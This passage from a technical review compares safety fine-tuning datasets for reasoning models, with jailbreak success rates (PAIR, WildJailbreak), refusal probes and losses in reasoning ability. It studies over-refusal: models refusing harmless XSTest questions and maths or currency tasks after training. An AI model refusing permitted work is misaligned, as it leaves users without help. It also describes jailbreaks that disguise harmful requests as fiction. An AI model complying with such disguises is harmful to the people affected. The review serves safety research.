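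OpenAI's o3 model checked R1's responses for these faults before and after filtering. Filtering with ReasoningShield made most of them rarer, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. This is probably because a trace that refuses to explain a bomb but offers to write the detective scene around it contains nothing dangerous, so the filter keeps it while removing worse traces.

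Weak vacillation in the training examples caused many of the safety failures. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B distillation on sets of 250 examples. With ordinary filtering, 45% of attacks succeeded. Removing examples with any of the other four faults brought no improvement, but also removing those with weak vacillation cut the success rate to 21%. The model had apparently learned to compromise from examples where doing so was harmless, and then made harmful compromises when attacked.

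This gives a reason for STAR-1's filter that the STAR-1 paper's own comparison does not, because it shows that a response can pass a safety judge and still be bad training data. It may also explain SafeChain's weakness, since SafeChain consists of responses that an R1 model wrote without guidance and that passed a safety judge. In tests by Lee and colleagues, training on SafeChain even raised Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 41.2%.

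Only 6.6% of R1's responses were free of all five faults, close to the 5.8% of STAR-1's pool that earned top marks. Keeping only those responses would waste about fourteen examples in fifteen, so Zhang and colleagues gave R1 better instructions instead. One instruction, borrowed from the RealSafe project, was to look out for risks. Their own version added instructions to refuse harmful requests immediately, consider no alternative way of fulfilling them, and open the answer with "Sorry". Averaged over the four models, PAIR's success rate fell from 63% with unguided responses to 13% with responses generated using their version.

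Part of that fall probably reflects a lower threshold for refusing, since the instruction rules out the partial help that STAR-1's policies encourage. Still, the fall suggests that a strict filter mainly helps by removing badly written examples, and there are fewer of those to remove when the teacher writes good ones.

### Diversity, and the number of examples again

STAR-1's remaining principle, diversity, is untested, because Wang and colleagues do not compare their balanced set with an unbalanced one in the preprint. They could have picked 1,000 of their 2,368 top-scoring examples, either at random or from the few largest sources, and repeated the training, which took only six GPU-hours.

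The Tsinghua results offer some indirect evidence that varied subject matter is less important than Wang and colleagues assume. Zhang and colleagues took all their harmful training prompts from 200 questions in one benchmark, while STAR-1 drew on 18 sources. Yet when they tested the published STAR-1 models alongside their own, the PAIR attack succeeded on 42% of questions with STAR-1's 7B model and 12% with theirs. At 32B, the figures were 46% and 8%. On 50 plain questions, STAR-1's 7B model did slightly better, giving no unsafe responses while theirs gave two.

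The narrow set disguised its questions in 20 different ways, so it was diverse in that respect. STAR-1's diversity may have been the wrong kind for this test. A model seems to need examples of disguised questions to learn to recognise them, but it may need only a few examples of each kind of harm, or none if it learned about those harms in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. The 7B model was much safer with 1,000 than with 100, whichever kind of trace they used. This seems to contradict the claim that ten examples are enough, but the models given fewer examples probably also got less training. In batches of 48, one pass through 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones takes 23 weight updates, while one pass through 100 of each takes five. Unless extra passes made up the difference, the experiment changed the amount of training along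 with the amount of data.

The size of each update matters too. In the same study, training on the same 1,000 examples left the model far less safe at a learning rate of 0.000001 than at 0.000005. Xie and colleagues used a rate ten times higher than that for their ten examples. A fair test of dataset size would fix the learning rate and the number of updates, and vary only the number of distinct examples.

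The effect of using more than a thousand examples is also unclear. RealSafe-R1 used 15,000, written with the same instruction to watch for risks that Zhang and colleagues tried on their 1,000. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the published 7B RealSafe model gave unsafe responses 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the model trained on the smaller set. At 32B the figures were 5.3% and 7.3%. The prompts also differ, so size may not explain the whole gap. But with a better instruction, 1,000 examples gave 6.7% at 7B and 3.3% at 32B, which is about as good as fifteen times the data.

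### What happens without the trace

To see whether the reasoning matters, Wang and colleagues deleted the traces from STAR-1, kept the answers, and trained three models again with the same settings. Average safety rates in percent:

| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 | 5.1 |

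They conclude that reasoning models need safety reasoning in their training data, and that larger models need it less because they have already learned more about safety in pretraining. The trend is suggestive, but it is based on three models, and the two larger ones differ more in family than in size. Training the 8B model on answers alone achieved 87% of the improvement from training with reasoning traces. Most of the shortfall was on WildJailbreak, where the safety rate was 10 points lower, compared with 2 points on StrongREJECT.

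Zhang and colleagues ran a more extreme version of the experiment, in which every harmful prompt got an empty trace and the same one-sentence refusal. The 7B distillation gave unsafe answers to 60% of plain questions before this training and 62% after. Wang and colleagues had raised the same model's safety rate on StrongREJECT from 36% to 89% without any traces, so the missing trace can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

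A likely cause is the balance of the training text. The fixed refusals are 17 tokens long and the harmless examples average 1,428, so a thousand refusals come to 17,000 tokens and the hundred harmless examples to about 143,000. If every token counts equally in the loss, as in ordinary fine-tuning code, the refusals supplied only about a tenth of the training signal. Safety examples with short traces from GPT-4o supplied about half.

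The model trained on empty traces left the trace empty and refused when it recognised a harmful request. When it failed to recognise one, it wrote a trace as usual and sometimes complied. These failures show that the training added a second way of responding without changing how the model behaved when it wrote a trace.

Qwen3-14B is the exception, giving unsafe responses only 1.3% of the time with empty traces, its lowest rate. The Qwen3 models have a mode that skips reasoning, so an empty trace may be more natural for them. But Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test fell from 63.9 to 25.9, perhaps because it had begun to skip its reasoning there too.

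Lee and colleagues have results for the smaller Qwen3 models that point the same way. They compared STAR-1 with DirectRefusal, the dataset whose traces consist of one stock sentence. Averaging their three tests of harmfulness, the harmful-response rate of Qwen3-0.6B was 62.6% before training, 48.4% after STAR-1 and 30.7% after DirectRefusal. At 4B, the two datasets were almost equal, at 24.9% and 24.2%. So the smallest model gained most from having almost no reasoning, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found with their 1.5B distillation. It paid for this by refusing 84% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 22% after STAR-1. (Lee and colleagues used LoRA for both, which may have weakened STAR-1.)

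These results are easier to reconcile if the trace matters because the model will write one anyway. A distilled model has learned from hundreds of thousands of examples to reason before answering. If its safety examples leave out the reasoning, it can refuse when its trace is empty, but once it starts reasoning, it is likely to work on the request as before. Safety examples that include traces change what the model writes in its own.

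On this account, the trace needs a clear judgement but not a long argument. The rest of the Tsinghua table fits this. GPT-4o's short traces averaged 155 tokens, and its checklists, which go through eight kinds of harm, averaged 176. Both did about as well as R1's firm refusals at 397 tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared traces for a request to make ricin and found that the long one also considered whether the user might be curious or joking, then reached the same verdict as the short ones. R1-ACT's one-sentence verdicts and SAFEPATH's eight tokens also fit.

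The written policies could still be useful for requests where refusal isn't the obvious response. Nearly all these scores measure whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, some of them disguised, so a model could lose all the policies' finer guidance without its safety rate changing.

### Choosing examples by where refusal collapses

STAR-1's filter looks only at the quality of the example. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, look instead at the model they want to repair. They trained a linear probe that reads the internal activation $h_j$ at token *j* and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

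$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b)$$

They fitted the probe's parameters, *w* and *b*, on 256 examples, a mix of refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary chat responses, and then applied the probe at every token of a trace. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score rises as the model reads and reasons about a harmful request, and levels off at about the same level as in safer models. It then drops abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the trace and open the answer. Safer models show little or no drop.

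Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads brought harmful responses below 10%. Since this kind of surgery can damage other abilities, they used the drop to choose training data instead. For each prompt *x* they took the score at the plateau, *I*, and the score after the drop, *I′*:

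$$\text{MS}(x) = I(x) - I'(x)$$

A high value means that the model seemed about to refuse and then changed course. They ranked WildJailbreak's training prompts by this measure and fine-tuned on the top 700. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of harmful responses for the 8B distillation and then the 7B one:

| Selection method | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
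| No training | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 |
| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 |
| Llama-Guard as judge | 5,616 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 |
| Largest drop in refusal | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 |

Yin and colleagues describe this as similar safety for far less data. The result is impressive for 700 examples, but training on the full set left only a sixth to a third as many harmful responses on WildJailbreak. The comparison with the other filters is less meaningful than it looks, because keyword rules and Llama-Guard simply accept or reject each example. The totals of 21,566 and 5,616 are how many examples passed, not how many were needed to reach that level of safety. A few hundred of the examples Llama-Guard chose might have done just as well.

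The paper's main comparison lacks a control with 700 examples chosen at random. The results therefore show that 700 examples can be enough, but not that the drop in refusal is a good way to choose them.

The probe may partly detect harmful subject matter rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples from everyday chat. If so, the plateau would show only that the model has identified the request as harmful, not that it is preparing to refuse. That would still fit the evidence for latent knowledge. Another result in the paper fits it too. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

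### Five hundred examples of answering first

Random selection has some support from work on Answer-Then-Check, a ByteDance method in which the model drafts an answer before it judges the request. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a jailbreak can hide a harmful purpose more easily in the question than in the answer. A request may look like a scene from a novel, but a draft that explains how to make a weapon is plainly dangerous.

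In each training response, the model summarises the answer it would naturally give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. Only the last part is meant for the user. For self-harm, the examples replace a flat refusal with a supportive reply.

Cao and colleagues needed summaries of harmful answers for their data, which models trained to refuse harmful requests won't write. They used Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed refusals from its training data, and had a Qwen model shorten its answers. A Llama model, given the relevant policy, then wrote the safety check. They used Llama-Guard to remove harmful prompts with safe answers and harmless prompts with unsafe ones, and another filter to remove self-contradictory checks.

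This left 80,426 examples, 56% of them harmless. Cao and colleagues drew random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, without ranking examples for quality or balancing them by category, and report that training on 500 works about as well as training on the whole set. A random 500 would contain only about 220 harmful prompts, roughly 140 of them jailbreaks. Selecting the best examples may therefore be unnecessary as long as every example follows a good recipe. The Tsinghua results with better instructions also suggest this.

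Answer-Then-Check seems to conflict with one of the Tsinghua findings, because it deliberately puts harmful details in the trace, which Zhang and colleagues count as a fault. The difference may be that its traces always go on to a definite verdict about the harmful text, so the student learns to inspect the draft. The approach is still risky for a freely downloadable model, because anyone who runs it can read the draft. Cao and colleagues offer a reinforcement learning version that also rewards the model for keeping the draft safe.

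### Safety from trick questions

One route to a safer model uses almost no safety data. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of STAR-1, trained models at Huawei on 72,000 trick questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese internet forum. One question asks whether deleting all the wrong answers would make homework completely correct. Another asks whether a wallet that got lighter during a shopping trip means its owner is healthier. The idea is that a model that learns not to take a question at face value will also recognize a jailbreak.

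They trained by on-policy self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model corrects the student's own response *y* to each question *x*. In this version the copy also sees a hint *u* that explains the trap:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D\big(p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid x, u, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *D* measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are. The student never sees the hint, and nothing in the objective rewards refusal. For comparison, the group also fine-tuned on 5,000 safety examples, half of them plainly harmful requests and half harmless but sensitive ones, with no jailbreaks. The figures are percentages of WildJailbreak responses that a judge model called unsafe or controversial:

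| Model | Untrained | Trick questions | Safety data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 83 | 72 | 83 | 73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82 | 64 | 74 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 47 | 65 | 41 |

Training on trick questions worked better against jailbreaks than training on the safety data for all three models. The safety examples did not change the distilled model's jailbreak score, which supports the suspicion that training on plain requests does little to protect against disguised ones. Across three safety tests and three models, trick questions alone lowered the rate of unsafe answers in eight of nine cases, by 9.2 points on average. They also slightly reduced refusals of harmless XSTest questions, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer.

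Adding trick questions before the safety data lowered the rate in all nine cases, by an average of 12 points compared with safety data alone. Adding them to SInternal, a stronger method that includes reinforcement learning, had a smaller average benefit of 2.4 points, and two of the nine results got worse.

Wang, Xu and colleagues explain the transfer with a simple model of how a prompt is represented inside the network:

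$$h = Wz + Vn$$

The vector *z* represents the prompt's meaning and *n* its wording. A jailbreak changes *n* by δ and leaves *z* unchanged, so it shifts the representation by *V*δ. Trick questions teach the model to ignore misleading wording, which shrinks the effect of *V* in the directions those questions cover. A jailbreak should then become less effective to the extent that it misleads in similar ways. The group did not measure any of these quantities, so the mathematics describes how transfer could happen but is not evidence that it did.

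Their analysis of the traces fits this explanation rather poorly. If trick questions helped models see through disguises, training on them should have made the models better at identifying the real request in a jailbreak. Among models given the same safety training, those that had also seen trick questions were hardly better at this, with changes between −1.9 and +1.1 points. However, their reasoning came under the control of a safety rule before any harmful planning began more often, by 14 to 16 points. The models already understood the requests and became more likely to act on that understanding, much as advocates of tiny refusal datasets would predict.

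The experiment does not rule out two simpler explanations. It has no control that applies the same self-distillation to ordinary questions, so the training method may account for some of the effect. Also, 681 of the 72,000 questions concern safety. That is under 1% of the data, but it is more safety-related examples than SAFEPATH used and not far short of the number in STAR-1. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not trained without these questions, so part of the effect could come from this small safety subset.

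## How much reasoning ability is lost

Wang and colleagues report that training on STAR-1 reduced reasoning ability by about one point, averaged over five models. Most developers would accept that loss in exchange for a much safer model. But when Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same 1,000 examples, its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. That drop removes almost all the benefit of reasoning training, since the Qwen chat model that s1.1-7B is derived from scores 40.2% on the same tests.

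Huang and colleagues named this cost the safety tax, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give it a formal definition. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning problems, and let $\theta_0$ be its weights before safety training. The tax is then

$$T(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

STAR-1's mean loss of 1.1 points across five models includes a 1.3-point gain by the 32B model, which offsets part of the other four models' losses. Counting that gain as zero raises the mean loss to 1.3 points.

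The definition of the tax covers every kind of wrong answer, whether the model has lost the ability to solve equations, can still solve them but refuses to, or runs out of space before it reaches the answer. These failures need different remedies, and the published scores rarely show which one occurred.

### The same data, measured twice

Both groups used full fine-tuning and went through the data five times, but they trained different models at different learning rates and tested them differently. Three tests appear in both studies. Here are the scores before and after training on STAR-1, in percent, for s1.1-7B and for the R1 distillation of the same size:

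| Test | R1-distilled Qwen 7B (Wang and colleagues) | s1.1-7B (Xie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.2 → 87.4 | 81.4 → 54.3 |
| GPQA | 46.0 → 41.4 | 39.9 → 31.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.3 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 11.0 |
| Average change | −1.0 | −17.8 |

The gap is just as wide on the shared tests, so the choice of tests cannot explain it.

Differences in token limits might explain some of it. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and the answer together, while Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768. A model that hits the limit before answering gets no credit, which probably matters most on hard problems. Before safety training, s1.1-32B scored about the same on MATH-500 under the 5,000-token limit (92.6%) as in the tests by Huang and colleagues (91.6%), but it solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems under that limit and 12 in Huang's tests. However, the limit could only produce a loss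 if it hurt the model more after safety training than before, and there is no obvious reason why it would, since STAR-1's traces are short. The limit is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but nobody has checked by repeating the evaluation with a higher one.

The grading looks less trustworthy. The chat model that s1.1-7B was built on scores 19.2% on MATH-500 in one study, while Wang and colleagues report 65.2% for what appears to be the same model. The two groups' safety scores for it agree to within two points. Chat models seldom need 5,000 tokens, so the grader may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, s1.1-7B scores 11.0% after STAR-1 and 4.3% after R1-ACT. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often be giving no usable answer after R1-ACT. R1-ACT's harmful examples have no answer, so the model may have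 learned to leave exam questions unanswered too. This is also an inference, since Xie and colleagues do not count how many answers were empty, unfinished or refusals.

### The experiment that named the tax

The choice of model is a more promising explanation. DeepSeek's distilled models learned to reason from about 800,000 examples, whereas s1.1-7B learned from 1,000, so training on another thousand might easily undo what it learned.

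Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this in March 2025, although they had a different purpose. SafeChain's makers had reported that safety training could leave reasoning intact or even improve it, and Huang's group wanted to check. They took three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes at a learning rate of 0.00005. One dataset was DirectRefusal, with its single stock trace. The other was a sample of plainly harmful requests from SafeChain, with full-length traces. GPQA scores in percent:

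| Model | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek's 32B distillation | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |

Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by seven points and LIMO-32B's by eight. It lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by one point, or two questions out of 198. The data and learning rate were the same, so the choice of model does seem to matter. That choice offers limited protection, however, because fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered the distilled model's score by 15 points as well.

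The group also tested s1.1-32B on AIME and MATH-500. Its average over the three tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal score is lower than the 40.8% scored by the chat model that s1.1-32B was built from, before its reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and reasoning, because DirectRefusal also made the models far safer than SafeChain did. The LIMO result doesn't fit this. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by eight points, yet the model's harmful-response rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Some of the loss is therefore damage from further training, and a better recipe might avoid it without giving up any safety.

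### How hard the training pushes

Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate as Huang's group, which is five times STAR-1's. They do not report the batch size for full fine-tuning. If it was 128, as for STAR-1, the weights could move about five times as far as in STAR-1's training. If it was 16, they could move about forty times as far.

Neither of the two conflicting studies varies the learning rate alone and measures reasoning, so the learning rate's role is also an inference. The LoRA experiments by Lee and colleagues give it some support. They trained seven models on a version of DirectRefusal built from WildJailbreak prompts, and reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.5 points. Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal had lowered the scores of s1.1-7B by 39 points and s1.1-32B by 31. The gentler training could still make a model safer. It cut the 8B distillation's harmful-response rate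 on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 0.6%, while lowering its reasoning score by 4.7 points. But the models differ as well as the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting.

Training on STAR-1 itself lowered the same seven models' scores by an average of 0.9 points. This only partly confirms the original figure, because LoRA left some of the models barely trained. The 7B distilled model still gave harmful answers to 48% of StrongREJECT prompts after LoRA, compared with 1% after the full fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues used.

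A better check comes from Sun and colleagues, whose STAR-1 models are about as safe as the originals. On a partly different set of tests, the 1.5B distillation fell from 45.9% to 43.5% and the 7B one from 65.5% to 61.5%. These losses, 2.5 and 4.0 points, are each about a point larger than those in the STAR-1 paper. Sun and colleagues also report a drop from 73.4% to 68.7% for the 14B model, but the second figure is doubtful. The trained model's scores on MATH-500 (88.6), HumanEval (79.9) and general knowledge (65.9) are identical to those Wang and colleagues had already published. Sun's group seems to have compared its own measurement of the model before safety training with the other group's measurement after it.

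A loss of one to four points is therefore a reasonable estimate for R1 distillations trained as the STAR-1 paper recommends. The 17-point loss comes from a more fragile model, much harsher training and a questionable grader, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

### Learning in another model's words

Xie and colleagues think the harm comes instead from training a model on text it would not have written itself. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's traces, and GPT-4o wrote R1-ACT's verdicts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in such text, and the training signal is generally strongest for the tokens the model found least likely. Under this mismatch hypothesis, the model learns the other model's writing style along with the refusals, and the change also affects its work on mathematics.

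Huang and colleagues had already suggested a similar explanation for why SafeChain reduced the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's distillation so little. A larger model from the same family had written SafeChain's responses, so their style would have been close to the distillation's own. But the distillation also became only slightly safer, with its harmful-response rate falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. Training on data in a similar style may simply have changed the model less in every respect.

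Xie's group tested the idea with a method called Distribution-Grounded Refinement, in which the model rewrites its own training data. The model receives the trace from an existing example, with an instruction to express the reasoning in its own words. It then rewrites the answer in the same way. If *f* is the model before safety training, *y* the original trace or answer, and *q* the instruction, the new text is

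$$\tilde{y} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid y, q)$$

Two filters catch failed rewrites, which are replaced with the original text. The first catches rewrites that haven't finished after 5,000 tokens. The second searches for phrases such as "rephrase" or "here's a rewrite", which show that the model has started discussing its task instead of doing it. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual.

The untrained s1.1-7B has a reasoning average of 57.8. After training on each dataset, in its original and its rewritten form, the averages were:

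| Dataset | Reasoning: original → rewritten | Safety rate: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 → 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 → 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 → 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, with little effect on safety. On s1.1-32B, it raised the average after DirectRefusal from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before any safety training. With STAR-1, it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost, so even if the hypothesis is right, it explains little of the disagreement over STAR-1.

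This pattern may also mean that rewriting helps by making the traces more varied. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence as the trace a thousand times, and R1-ACT relies on stock phrases. Rewriting breaks up this repetition, whereas STAR-1's traces were already varied. Having a different model paraphrase the data would show whether the benefit comes from variety or from the model's own wording, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

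Their printed examples also suggest that the rewritten text may not be in the model's usual style. When Huang's group asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word, its trace opened with "Okay, so someone asked" and a "Hmm". R1's trace in STAR-1 for a request to break into a gun safe opens in almost the same way. The rewritten version is a short summary with labels such as "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". The model wrote it in reply to an instruction to rewrite something, which is a different task from thinking about a request. For STAR-1, the method may have made the traces less like the model's usual style.

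Only one result in the paper shows no loss of reasoning ability. Trained on rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights, s1.1-7B reached a safety rate of 98.7 and a reasoning average of 59.2. The figures for the same training on the original data would be a useful comparison, but they are suspicious. Five of the scores, including those on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, are identical to the untrained model's, while the GPQA score differs by 3.5 points. Either the training hardly affected the model or some of the figures are in the wrong row.

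### More examples, larger losses

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 unrewritten DirectRefusal examples. They compared its responses to MATH-500 problems with the original model's, using four measures of similarity in wording and meaning. With more examples, the responses became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept the total at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were.

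The two experiments share one condition, 600 examples with none rewritten, but got different results for it, 16.4% and 29.0%. The paper doesn't explain why, but the figures most likely come from different tests. The 66.4% is well above the untrained model's four-test average, so it is probably a score on one of the easier tests, such as MATH-500, where training on all 1,000 rewritten examples gave 65.6%. The 16.4% is closer to the four-test average of 18.5% after training on the full original dataset.

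If both figures come from the same test, two runs of one recipe differ by 12.6 points, perhaps because each used a different random sample of examples. A gap that large is possible, since Huang's group and Xie's group both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with what looks like the same recipe, and their models scored 48.8% and 74.4% on MATH-500. With that much variation, the 3.4 points that rewriting gained on STAR-1 would not be evidence that rewriting helps.

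Refusals to answer mathematics problems could also explain the link between similarity and accuracy. Xie and colleagues report that the trained models keep repeating safety sentences from their training data, and say this is why their responses to these problems share so few words with the untrained model's. A model that answers an algebra question with "I should not answer this question" will score badly on both similarity and accuracy, though it may be as good at algebra as before. In the SAFEPATH experiments, the model refused to convert a currency when a harsher opening sentence was tried. Much of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal could come from such refusals, which would be easy to count.

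### ThinkSafe: the model writes its own examples

Lee and colleagues share the mismatch hypothesis, but in ThinkSafe a frozen copy of the model writes every training response from scratch instead of starting from another model's text. They insert an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then reasons about the request and usually refuses. It answers harmless prompts without an added instruction. Llama-Guard filters out unsafe responses to both kinds of prompt. The training data omits the instruction, so the model learns to respond to the harmful prompt alone as it did when told to refuse.

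The guard rejected fewer than 1% of the responses that the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models gave to harmful prompts, and only 12.9% of those from the 1.5B R1 distillation. Putting the instruction after the prompt worked about equally well. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent made it less safe, but its reasoning scores were about the same with all four versions of the instruction.

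The theory behind the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose that *p* gives the probability of each response *y* that the untrained model might write to a certain prompt, and that *a* is the total probability of the responses that the guard would accept. Let $p^+$ be the model's distribution over accepted responses only, scaled up so that it adds to 1. Finally, let *r* be any distribution over accepted responses, such as the filtered output of a teacher. The lemma is

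$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

This decomposition follows from the fact that $p = a\,p^+$ for every accepted response. The first term is the distance added by giving up unsafe responses, and it is the same for every teacher. The second is the extra distance added when the teacher's distribution over safe responses differs from the model's own. It is zero only when *r* equals $p^+$, so the model's own accepted responses are the closest possible safe target.

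As an example, suppose that the guard accepts three responses, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Then *a* is 0.50, and $p^+$ is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A teacher that weights the same responses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has

$$-\log 0.5 = 0.69, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+) = 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.6} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.1} = 0.90$$

and the total is 1.59. The teacher's responses are all safe, yet more than half of the distance comes from its taste in refusals.

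ThinkSafe reaches this minimum only on harmless prompts. On harmful ones, the added instruction changes which refusals the model prefers, so it brings some extra distance of its own. Lee and colleagues account for this in a theorem. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ the teacher's average extra distance on harmless and harmful prompts, and *H* the extra distance due to the instruction. The teacher's total distance exceeds ThinkSafe's by

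$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

This is positive unless the instruction distorts the model's refusals much more than the teacher would. The theorem does not guarantee better reasoning, and Lee's group notes that distance alone does not determine a model's performance.

As a rough check on how far each dataset was from the model's own writing, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data, which it had generated itself, and 7.35 on STAR-1's. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to tokens was about 65% for its own data and about 14% for STAR-1.

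### When unfamiliar text does harm

Reasoning averages on four tests, in percent, with the difference from the untrained model in brackets:

| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 41.7 (−3.3) | 39.9 (−5.1) | 44.0 (−1.0) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 65.0 (+0.2) | 60.9 (−3.9) | 64.4 (−0.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.6 (+0.2) | 73.9 (−0.5) | 77.2 (+2.7) |
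| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.6 (+2.5) | 78.7 (+2.6) | 78.4 (+2.3) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 53.8 | 52.2 (−1.6) | 53.5 (−0.2) | 57.3 (+3.5) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 69.2 | 68.2 (−1.0) | 69.3 (+0.1) | 69.6 (+0.4) |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 67.7 | 64.5 (−3.2) | 64.1 (−3.6) | 67.6 (−0.1) |

No model loses more than a point after ThinkSafe, and on average the models score about a point higher. The method seems to preserve reasoning ability, but the scores aren't good evidence that it improves reasoning, since most of the 1.5B distilled model's gain comes from the tiny AIME test.

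The results for Qwen3-1.7B are a problem for the mismatch hypothesis. STAR-1's text has much higher perplexity under this model than the model's own text, yet training on STAR-1 did not lower its reasoning score, and it scored slightly worse after ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, all six methods raised the average, including DirectRefusal. The gains are on GPQA and, for four of the six methods, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on AIME, the hardest test, mostly stayed level or fell. A thousand refusals are unlikely to have taught the model science, so training probably taught it to finish its answers or put them in the expected format.

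The hypothesis fits the results much better when models from different families exchange training data. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B R1 distillation each write a ThinkSafe dataset, then trained each model on the other's. Both became worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, falling to about 42%, while the model it was imitating scored 53.8%, so a drop to its weaker teacher's level can't explain the whole loss. Both models also got worse when they repeated the exchange with Qwen3-8B and the 7B distillation, even though the distillation was learning from Qwen3-8B, the better reasoner.

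The amount of text may explain why Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when trained on another model's text, while STAR-1's text caused no loss. The exchanged datasets cover most of SafeChain's 40,000 prompts, many of which are harmless questions with a full trace and answer, so they give the student thousands of demonstrations of how another model thinks about ordinary problems. STAR-1 has a thousand short demonstrations of how another model refuses harmful requests. If this explanation is right, mismatch is a serious danger for large datasets but a minor one for small datasets, at least with gentle training. An exchange limited to a thousand harmful prompts would test this.

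Safety training can damage reasoning even when the wording is familiar to the model. Lee's group deleted the traces from the model's own refusals and left everything else in place. Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, although the model had written all of the training text itself. They suspect that making a model think about some prompts and not others disrupts its habit of thinking. DirectRefusal, with its one-line traces, may do harm in the same way, which would help explain why it damages reasoning so much more than STAR-1 under the same harsh training.

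### Protecting reasoning during training

The easiest way to protect reasoning ability is to include some ordinary questions in the dataset. When Wang and colleagues added their 915 harmless examples to STAR-1, the average reasoning score of two models rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, but safety fell somewhat.

Sun and colleagues intervene in the training itself. They use reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety prompts and reasoning problems. At each step they calculate two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning, which give the changes to the weights that would help with each. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

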